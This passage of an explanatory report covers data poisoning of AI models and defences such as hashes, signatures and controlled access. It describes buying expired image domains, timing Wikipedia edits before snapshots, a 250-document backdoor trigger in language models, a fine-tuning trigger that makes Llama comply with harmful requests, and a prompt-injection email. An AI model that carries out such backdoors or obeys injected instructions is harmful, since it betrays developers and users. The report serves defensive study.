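# Protecting AI training data from poisoning through documented development steps and controlled access

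## What data integrity and data poisoning mean

An AI model gets its behaviour mostly from examples. Developers gather training data, which may be text, images, labels or ratings, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit that data. Anyone who can change the data can therefore change the model without touching its code. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to alter what the model does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later targets include image classifiers, malware detectors and the language models behind chatbots.

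Official guidance usually recommends documenting each step of a model's development and limiting who can access the data. How much this can help depends on who can write to the training data, and that changes from step to step.

### Who can write to the data at each step

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data to a finished model. For a large language model, it begins when programs called crawlers download web pages in bulk. Anyone who can publish a page, or comment on someone else's, can add to this data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read in full. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training.

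In the next step, curation, software extracts the text from each page, removes duplicates and discards whatever looks like junk. An outsider has no access to that software but can write text that it is likely to let through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that filters may remove some of the poison before any model trains on it. The engineers who write the filters have far more power than the outsider, because changing a single rule can admit or delete a whole category of documents.

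Labelling adds to each example the answer the model should learn, such as "spam". Classifiers and the later stages of a chatbot's training depend on labels, but the text used in a language model's first training does not need them. Labels come from employees, contractors, users who press a button, or other software. The data is then stored where employees, administrators, and any intruder who has taken over one of their accounts can write to it.

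Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, reads the data without changing it, though whoever starts the run chooses which files it reads. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, using much smaller datasets to train particular behaviour. To fine-tune InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, people wrote ideal answers and compared alternative ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, whose data anyone on the web can reach, from later stages, where an attack requires access that ordinary web users lack.

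In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that each stage of post-training draws on different sources, some of them potentially untrustworthy. They studied cases where one attacker poisons the example answers and another poisons the preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better. In one common pipeline, the attacks worked only in combination. A developer who inspects each stage separately could therefore approve both poisoned datasets.

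Before release, testers run the model on examples held back from training. Anyone who can edit this test set can hide a fault by deleting the examples that would expose it. After release, user feedback often becomes training data for the next version. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, asks developers to protect this feedback to the same standard as the original training data. NIST observes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and deploy it, so the complete record of one model may be split among them.

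### Kinds of poisoning in a set of 1,000 emails

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails, 500 labelled spam and 500 labelled legitimate. The crudest thing an attacker might want is to make the filter useless. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this to SpamBayes, a popular filter that gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Leaving out a smoothing step, the score of a word is

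score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it.

If the word "tender" occurs in 4 of the company's 500 legitimate emails and in no spam, its score is 0. The attacker then sends ten junk emails containing the word, which the company correctly files as spam. The share s rises from 0 to 10/510, or about 2%, while h stays at 0.8%. The score rises to about 0.71, so the word now counts as evidence of spam. An attacker who pastes a whole dictionary into each email does the same to thousands of words at once.

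Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by controlling 1% of its training messages. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much data the attack added, because dictionary emails are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the entire original data set. NIST calls such attacks availability attacks and notes that they usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

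A targeted attack is much harder to notice. In the 2008 work's example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer junk mail full of the rival's name, products and staff, and the filter learns to associate those words with junk mail while treating other mail much as before. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

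This difference matters for defence. The same researchers trained small filters with and without each suspect email and discarded any email that clearly made the filter worse. In a small preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not identify the emails aimed at a single bid, because their damage would appear only when the bid arrived, and no message in the training set resembled that bid.

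A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. To plant one in the 1,000 emails, an attacker with write access could insert the phrase "amber lighthouse" into 20 spam emails and relabel them as legitimate. A filter that learns the association will let through later spam containing the phrase and sort other mail normally. The attacker must both alter the training data and later send an email containing the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists text triggers ranging from single tokens to whole sentences and writing styles, so a search for odd phrases will not find them all. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor in language models with only 250 documents.

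Attackers differ in what they can change as well as in what they aim to do. Some can change only the labels. In label flipping, an attacker might mark 50 spam messages as legitimate without altering the emails themselves. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that flipping a small fraction of spam labels significantly weakened detection, whereas NIST warns that the method may need a large percentage of the data to reduce a model's overall performance. The effect probably depends largely on whether the attacker flips labels at random or chooses those that most affect the model.

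Spammers have tried data poisoning on Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes groups that reported huge quantities of spam as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers used a button that Gmail offers to every user, so they did not need to break in.

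Other attackers control the examples but not the labels. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) quotes a definition of clean-label attacks in which the poisoned examples look correctly labelled to an expert. The dictionary emails fit this definition because they were spam and the victim labelled them spam. NIST gives an example from malware detection, where attackers can upload files to shared threat databases and antivirus programs label them. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels. They are still difficult to defend against, because a second person who rechecks all 1,000 labels will find nothing to correct, and the attacker may never have had any access to the data set that an administrator could revoke.

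### Accidents and injected instructions

Training data can be bad without any attacker. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) distinguishes data that is "naturally bad" from data that someone has poisoned, and the only difference is intent. For example, an employee who wrongly marks an email as legitimate because they are tired produces the same file as one who was bribed to do it.

Investigators still want to know whether the corruption was accidental or deliberate, because a bribed employee may do it again. The NSA guidance offers a rule of thumb for a related problem, data drift, in which real-world data gradually diverges from the training data. A slow decline in a model's performance suggests drift, and an abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule works well enough for dictionary emails but poorly for backdoors, which cause no visible change in performance until someone uses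 the trigger. Innocent faults can also cause abrupt changes. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker gives malicious instructions to a finished model, is different from poisoning. For example, if a company uses a language model to sort its mail, a spammer can use an email to tell the model to ignore its instructions and mark the message as important. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST explains. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when the email is removed from the input. Poisoning stays in the model until someone retrains or repairs it, and it affects every user who meets the conditions that trigger it. Records of training data don't help against prompt injection unless the malicious text later enters a new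 training set.

### Unchanged data and sound data

Poisoning threatens what officials call the "integrity" of data, a term they use in two senses. NIST's security glossary defines *data integrity* narrowly, as data not having been altered without authorisation since it was created, sent or stored. A footnote to the NSA guidance quotes a broader US intelligence definition, the degree to which data deserves trust because of its origin and history, among other things.

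The *Data Integrity* entry in IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces a definition from a 2007 standard for industrial control systems. According to an attached note, integrity concerns whether data values have stayed constant, not the information they represent or whether their source can be trusted.

From here on, this report uses "data integrity" in the narrow sense and calls data "sound" if it was correct and free of poison when someone recorded it. Data can have either property without the other. If the attacker's ten emails containing "tender" arrive on Monday and the company seals its data set on Tuesday, the sealed set has integrity but is poisoned. An employee who corrects a wrong label without permission breaks the data's integrity but makes the data sounder. The same limit applies to content credentials, which attach signed information about origin and edits to a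 media file. The NSA guidance recommends them but quotes a caution that they cannot by themselves show whether the content is true.

### A hash and a signature on one altered label

People mostly use two cryptographic tools to show that data is unchanged. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing "spam" to "legitimate" in row 417 of the email file unpredictably flips roughly half of the bits. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

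The company computes the hash on Tuesday, records it, and computes it again before training on Friday. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. A single hash for the whole file does not show where, but a separate hash for each of the 1,000 rows would show that the change is in row 417. Neither method works if the attacker can also overwrite the recorded hashes, because they can alter the label and replace the old hash with one that matches the altered data.

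A digital signature solves that problem. The person responsible for the data set holds a secret key, and signing software uses it to compute a code from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the secret key can make a valid one. An attacker who alters row 417 can recompute the hash but can't produce a valid signature for it. Under the definition in NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, a signature shows only that data has not changed since it was signed, so if the label in row 417 was already wrong when the data set was signed, the data set would still pass the check.

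Signatures can also cover legitimate changes to a dataset. Under the NSA guidance, data owners should sign the original version, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. A bribed employee who falsifies a label through the normal editing tool therefore produces a valid signature. The data passes the check before training despite the false label, though the signature identifies the employee who made the change.

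### Four things a record might do

This report tests the claim that documenting each development step and controlling access protect training data. The claim goes back to the European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, a page of guidance on data ethics, restates the part on documentation, which requires developers to test and document their processes and data sets at each step, from planning to deployment. "Protect" can refer to at least four different effects, and a measure may achieve only one of them.

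Protection might block bad data before a model learns from it. Access control, meaning rules that a system enforces on who may read, add, change or delete data, can block the edit to row 417. A hash check at download can keep out a swapped file if the downloader discards files that fail. Data that was unsound from the start passes both, so stopping it requires judging the content or the people who supply it. Bursztein recommends capping how many training examples any one user can contribute and keeping a trusted set of messages that every new filter must classify correctly before launch. A company could keep perfect records without such measures, which belong to the "test" in "test and document".

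Records such as hashes and signatures can be used to detect changes that have already happened. To do this, someone has to compare the data with a trustworthy earlier version. The NSA guidance recommends that developers verify the database at every training run, and that they abort the run and audit the data if the check fails. Newly crawled web pages often have no earlier version to compare with.

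Tracing a fault to its source relies on provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it. Suppose the filter starts letting scams through in March. If the developers keep a log that people can add to but not delete from, investigators might find that one account relabelled 40 emails one night in January. They could then remove everything else that account had added or changed and retrain the filter. Tracing is the only one of these effects that can help with data that was bad from the start, because the log shows who supplied each email as well as who edited it. But someone has to notice the scams first, and the log identifies only accounts, so if the attacker used a stolen password, it would lead investigators to the wrong employee.

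Lastly, a record might deter attacks, because people who expect to find their name beside a change may decide not to make it. This is plausible for employees and contractors, who could lose their jobs, but much less so for an anonymous commenter on a website that a crawler will later visit. Deterrence is also the hardest of the four to measure, because attacks that people decided against can't be counted.

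## Expired web addresses and timed Wikipedia edits

Most early research on data poisoning assumed an attacker could already change the training set and studied how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get poison into a real dataset. They found that an attacker can buy abandoned web addresses that an image dataset still points to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before it makes one of its regular public copies. Neither method involves breaking into anyone's systems. The paper's measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and several dataset maintainers and Wikipedia have since changed what they publish.

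### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Models that match pictures to text learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Few organisations can publish that many images as files. The images in LAION-5B, a dataset with five billion entries, take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Maintainers of such datasets instead publish a table that lists each image's web address and the caption that appeared with it. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a program that downloads the images from their original websites.

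The table stays the same after publication, but the images may not. Suppose one row points to a photograph of an apple on a small orchard's website. The orchard has to keep paying to renew its domain name (the "example.org" part of the address). If the orchard closes and the payments stop, anyone can register the name and put a different image at the old address. Every later user of the dataset will then download that image, with the caption in the table still reading "apple". Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address.

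Maintainers can't prevent this by controlling access to their own systems. LAION, the organisation behind several of the largest image datasets, could fully restrict access to its table, but the images in LAION-400M are hosted on about 5.6 million domains that other people own.

The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to see how many had expired. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, the figure was 6.48%.

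Older datasets are easier to poison, but new ones are also vulnerable. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so the earliest addresses had time to lapse.

At July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of any of the datasets would have cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, later put the price of a 0.01% share as low as $10.

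### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain harms only people who download the dataset afterwards, and by 2022 many users might already have had a copy. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received over twelve months. They served no images, so requests for images received an ordinary "not found" reply.

The domains the researchers had bought received about 15 million requests a month, some of them from ordinary visitors and unrelated crawlers. To filter these out, the researchers counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. For Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, this rule reduced 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

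Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They describe this as six months of data, although the logging ran for twelve. People downloaded the billion-image datasets less often than the smaller recent ones, but those download counts understate how many people a swapped image can reach. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from the much larger LAION-2B-en, so an attack on the larger dataset also affects people who download only the smaller one.

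### A thousand replaced images

An attacker who buys a domain can change the images on it but not the captions, which remain in the maintainer's table. Earlier poisoning experiments on this kind of model had let the attacker control both, so it was unclear whether changing the images alone would be enough.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten categories, such as apples. For each category, they found 1,000 images whose captions contained the word and whose domains were for sale, and replaced them all with copies of a single unrelated picture. They then trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can label a new picture by finding the text that fits it best. After training on the same picture paired with 1,000 captions about apples, the model might label that picture an apple.

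It did so for six of the ten target pictures (60%). In a parallel test, the researchers paired ten harmless images with captions that LAION's data marked as unsafe, to see whether the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion would classify the images as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable. The paper gives the success rate as above 90% in one place and 90% in another, so the test succeeded for either nine or all ten images.

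One thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, or one in 400,000. $60 would buy 40 times that share, although an attacker who needs particular captions has fewer domains to choose from. The researchers budgeted $1,000 for each of the two tests.

The result is striking but rests on one poisoned model, because all twenty attacks took place in the same training run. Together they replaced up to 20,000 images. Each attack targeted a single picture that the researchers had picked in advance. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can make a model misjudge a chosen image, but not that the outsider could make it worse at recognising apples in general, which would probably take far more images.

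### The search for real attacks

The opportunity had existed for years, so the researchers checked whether anyone had used it. They looked for domains whose owners and images had both changed since a dataset's release.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions. Among domains with more than ten images, only one matched the pattern, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement to anyone requesting an image. A stricter comparison of the files flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had temporarily let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their images.

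LAION-400M was harder to check because the original files no longer existed. The researchers had only numerical summaries of the images from the dataset's release in November 2021, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

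This is fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack on Conceptual Captions. The evidence is much weaker for LAION-400M, because 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image and the researchers could look at only a small sample. Their own experiment had shown that a thousand images can be enough for an attack.

The search also ended in 2022, and people have since deliberately poisoned web data by other means. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a feed of flawed documents that changes with every request. The researchers collected 2,000 documents and found that each error they had confirmed by hand appeared only once. Searching the web for a known error therefore leads only back to the feed, so the researchers had to rely on crawl records to trace where the material had gone. Comparing files with their originals, as Carlini and colleagues did, would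 also fail because this text has no clean original.

### A hash for every image

Maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each image to the table when they first collect the image. The download program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Someone who buys the orchard's domain can remove the apple from the dataset but can't replace it with another image.

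When the study began, only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with such hashes, and hardly anyone checked them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each of these two datasets, only one could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program. LAION-5B also had a version with hashes, but they covered the text of the address and the caption, so they would still match if an attacker changed the image at the address.

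Carlini and colleagues contacted every maintainer before publishing. The maintainers of two Conceptual Captions datasets and four LAION datasets, including LAION-400M, then added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Reviewers for a leading security conference in 2024 complained that the paper's attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these protections. Three more large datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released without hashes after the first version of the paper appeared.

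Other projects do publish hashes. DataComp CommonPool is one of the largest public image datasets, with 12.8 billion entries, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists an image hash among the details in its table. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset for detecting dog droppings in photographs, is also distributed through networks that use a file's hash as its address. A changed file has a different address, so nobody can swap it unnoticed. However, a published hash protects only users whose software checks it.

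### What the check costs

There is a respectable reason for leaving the check out. In 2023 the researchers downloaded Conceptual Captions again and compared the result with files from 2018:

| Images in Conceptual Captions | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

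Most of the changes were probably innocent, since website owners routinely resize, crop and compress their pictures. A cryptographic hash cannot distinguish a smaller copy of the original from a different picture. Anyone who enforces the check loses two thirds of the dataset, and a model trained on the rest will probably perform worse. LAION made its hashes optional for this reason. According to Carlini and colleagues, many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

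The 2025 NSA guidance, which describes both of the paper's attacks, suggests that maintainers periodically download their own datasets again, look for images that have changed, and remove or flag any whose content is different. In principle, they could then approve the harmless changes and publish new hashes for them. This seems feasible for a few million images but not for LAION-400M, where 183 million images had changed in nine months.

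A looser fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, would allow many of the changed images to be kept, but it is easier to forge than SHA-256. A perceptual hash summarises how an image looks, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same value as the original or one close to it. COYO-700M includes these hashes. Because a perceptual hash ignores much of the detail in an image, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image little by little until its hash matches the one in the table. Researchers have demonstrated this against several perceptual hashes. The attack fails against SHA-256 because the attacker cannot tell from the hash whether each adjustment brings the image closer to a match.

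Older cryptographic hashes are also a poor choice. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages image classifiers through barely visible changes to their training images, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that it may be easy to make a poisoned file match an MD5 hash. This probably overstates the risk to images the attacker did not supply, since practical attacks on MD5 create two matching files together rather than imitate an existing one. But an attacker who supplied the original image could have prepared its replacement at the same time.

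A hash doesn't help if an attacker replaced the image before the maintainers recorded its hash. The LAION-400M hashes probably have a milder form of this weakness. The original files were gone, so the maintainers must have computed the hashes from a later download, after many images had changed.

Users also have to trust the table. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder with the maintainer's password, could give one user a different list of addresses and hashes from everyone else's. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording published tables in a public log so users can confirm they all received the same one.

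### Edits that survive in a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a malicious edit can reach AI training data even though other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling, so developers train models on the snapshots it offers instead. These snapshots, also called dumps, are files containing the whole encyclopaedia. A snapshot preserves each article as it stood when the copying program reached it. If a malicious edit is in place at that moment, it stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor repairs the live article five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

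Such an edit could reach many models. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and all the text in WikiText, a popular research dataset. It makes up a much smaller share of newer datasets, for example 1.5% of the Pile. The Israeli security research institute INSS (2026) still describes Wikipedia as a "primary vulnerability vector" for poisoning.

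The attack depends on predictable timing. In 2022, a program started copying English Wikipedia on two known dates each month. It went through the articles in a fixed order and took nearly a day. The researchers found that an outsider could predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

The researchers also needed to know how long bad edits last. Planting bad edits would have been unethical, so they used the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how quickly editors undid each other's changes. About 32% of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour.

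The researchers estimated from these figures that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. That percentage is the chance that any one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot, so an attacker who edited 1,000 articles once each could expect about 65 of the edits to be included. To poison 6.5% of the whole encyclopaedia, an attacker would have to edit every article, and Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocks on abusive users would stop them long before they finished.

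For a single edit, the 6.5% figure is closer to a minimum than a maximum, although the NSA guidance repeats it as "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". The researchers counted an edit as a failure whenever it might have come too late, and assumed the attacker tried each article only once. An attacker targeting a few particular articles could keep trying.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35, the attack was more likely to succeed than in English. A small encyclopaedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers also rely more on Wikipedia in these languages because there is less other text. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

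These estimates are rougher than the English one. To recognise undone edits, the researchers compiled lists of the words that editors in each language use when undoing a change, but none of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia.

### Why a hash of the snapshot does not help

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has long published hashes of its snapshots. Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), the status page for one small wiki, lists MD5 and SHA-1 values so that users can check their downloads for corruption.

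In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits Wikipedia before the file is created, so the hash covers the malicious sentence and the poisoned file passes every user's check. Hashes protect the image datasets only because their maintainers usually record an image's hash before an attacker gains control of the image.

### Random order and a day's delay

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes that would force a malicious edit to survive for longer. One is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker would no longer know when the program would reach a particular article, and the edit might have to stay in place for most of the copying period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia. If copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected would be

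1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896,

which the paper gives as 89.5%.

Random ordering would leave over 10% of articles exposed. This is more fairly compared with the 32% of undone edits that last more than an hour, because the researchers thought an attacker could get within an hour of the right moment. On that basis, random ordering would cut the risk by about two thirds. The attack's estimated 6.5% success rate is a less suitable comparison because it rests on deliberately cautious assumptions that the calculation for random ordering does not use.

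The real benefit may be somewhat smaller. The 2.5-hour average includes a few very slow corrections, and about a tenth of edits that are eventually undone last more than a day. Those would stay in place throughout the copying, whatever the order. The calculation also assumes that attackers do not use new accounts to restore their edits.

The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy the articles as usual but hold the copy for a day or so before releasing it, applying any corrections that trusted editors make to the live articles in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would let through about a tenth of the bad edits instead of half. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text from the copy.

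The hold is the stronger defence because it gives people time to judge the content, which neither a hash nor a random order does. However, it depends on those people noticing malicious edits. Attackers could choose articles that few editors watch, or languages with few moderators. They could also make changes that look harmless to a human reader but affect a model. The NSA guidance recommends both proposals and gives hidden watermarks as an example of an edit that reviewers would probably miss.

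### What Wikimedia has changed since

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and Wikimedia acknowledged it. The foundation changed its snapshots in January 2026, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision to publish snapshots once a month instead of twice and to introduce a new export system.

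Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) explains that the new system works from a stored table of every page's current version, which Wikimedia updates daily. For the new system's files, the foundation also replaced MD5 and SHA-1 hashes with SHA-256, which nobody has broken, as a developer proposed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). This makes it harder to tamper with a finished snapshot but does nothing to prevent frontrunning.

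*Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, cites guaranteed service levels and switching off the old system as reasons for the redesign. An earlier plan there aimed to reduce maintenance and halve the time for a monthly snapshot. Security is not among the stated reasons. If Wikimedia ever adopted random ordering, faster copying would be convenient for users but would weaken that protection. By the same formula, random ordering would protect only 79% of articles if copying took 12 hours instead of 24.

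The change has probably helped a little by accident, since an attacker now has 12 opportunities a year instead of 24. The 6.5% estimate describes the old copying process and can't be assumed to hold for the new one. The old process is still running, though. Wikimedia's download page marks its main text files as deprecated, but the developers have no plans to retire the version that contains current articles without their edit history, which is a natural choice for training data. Neither the January decision nor the download page mentions random ordering or a period of review.

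A regular schedule also has legitimate uses. When the mid-month snapshot did not appear in January 2026, one user complained that ending it without notice had broken people's workflows, and a developer agreed that the foundation should have given notice. Random ordering would not affect the schedule, though, and a one-day hold would barely affect it.

Without waiting for Wikimedia, developers could keep only the passages that appear in two successive monthly snapshots. This would remove any malicious edit that editors undid within the month, though the text would be slightly older. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, has also been working on a score that estimates how likely editors are to undo a revision. Developers could use this score to set doubtful revisions aside for checking.

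None of these methods works for the general web. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no trusted earlier version of most pages to compare with and no community of editors to remove bad changes. Carlini and colleagues could only suggest looking for agreement, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude everything that honest people have published only once.

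## How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker who can get text into a training set needs enough of it to change the model. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. In earlier pretraining experiments, for example, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of around 1,700 tokens each. On this view, a larger model would need even more, so the size of modern training sets is itself a defence.

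Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a small, fixed number of documents could poison a model. With 250 documents, they planted a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained, up to 13 billion parameters.

### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72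 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, a public collection of writing. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns this pattern produces gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger. In its account of the study, Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve the page.

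The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens that actually appear, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

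The researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, every size of model passed that mark easily:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison as a share of tokens | Approximate rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
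| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned data but showed the weakest effect, the opposite of what would be expected if the attack's strength depended on that share. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 500, it succeeded earlier in training but was not clearly stronger at the end.

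Anthropic's charts also show that the backdoor began to appear in the two largest models after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether their training set contained 250 or 500. The 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250. The true threshold for larger models may therefore be well below 250, which was the smallest number that worked of the three the researchers tried.

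Clean text probably fails to dilute the poison because it never contains the trigger, so it can't teach the model a different response to the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this may offset the extra clean data they are trained on.

A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German in response to a trigger. The researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Poisoned examples were less effective when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for each adjustment of the model's parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn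 the behaviour.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data, but the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. A hundredfold increase in the size of the dataset, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, made little difference. They summarised the results with a fitted formula,

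success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service gave a similar result. The language-switching trigger reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the dataset of 1,000, changing the learning rate moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

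Ordinary tests would not have exposed these models. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also scored higher on three standard sets of questions than a model fine-tuned without poison, although both scored lower than the original model.

### Limits of the result

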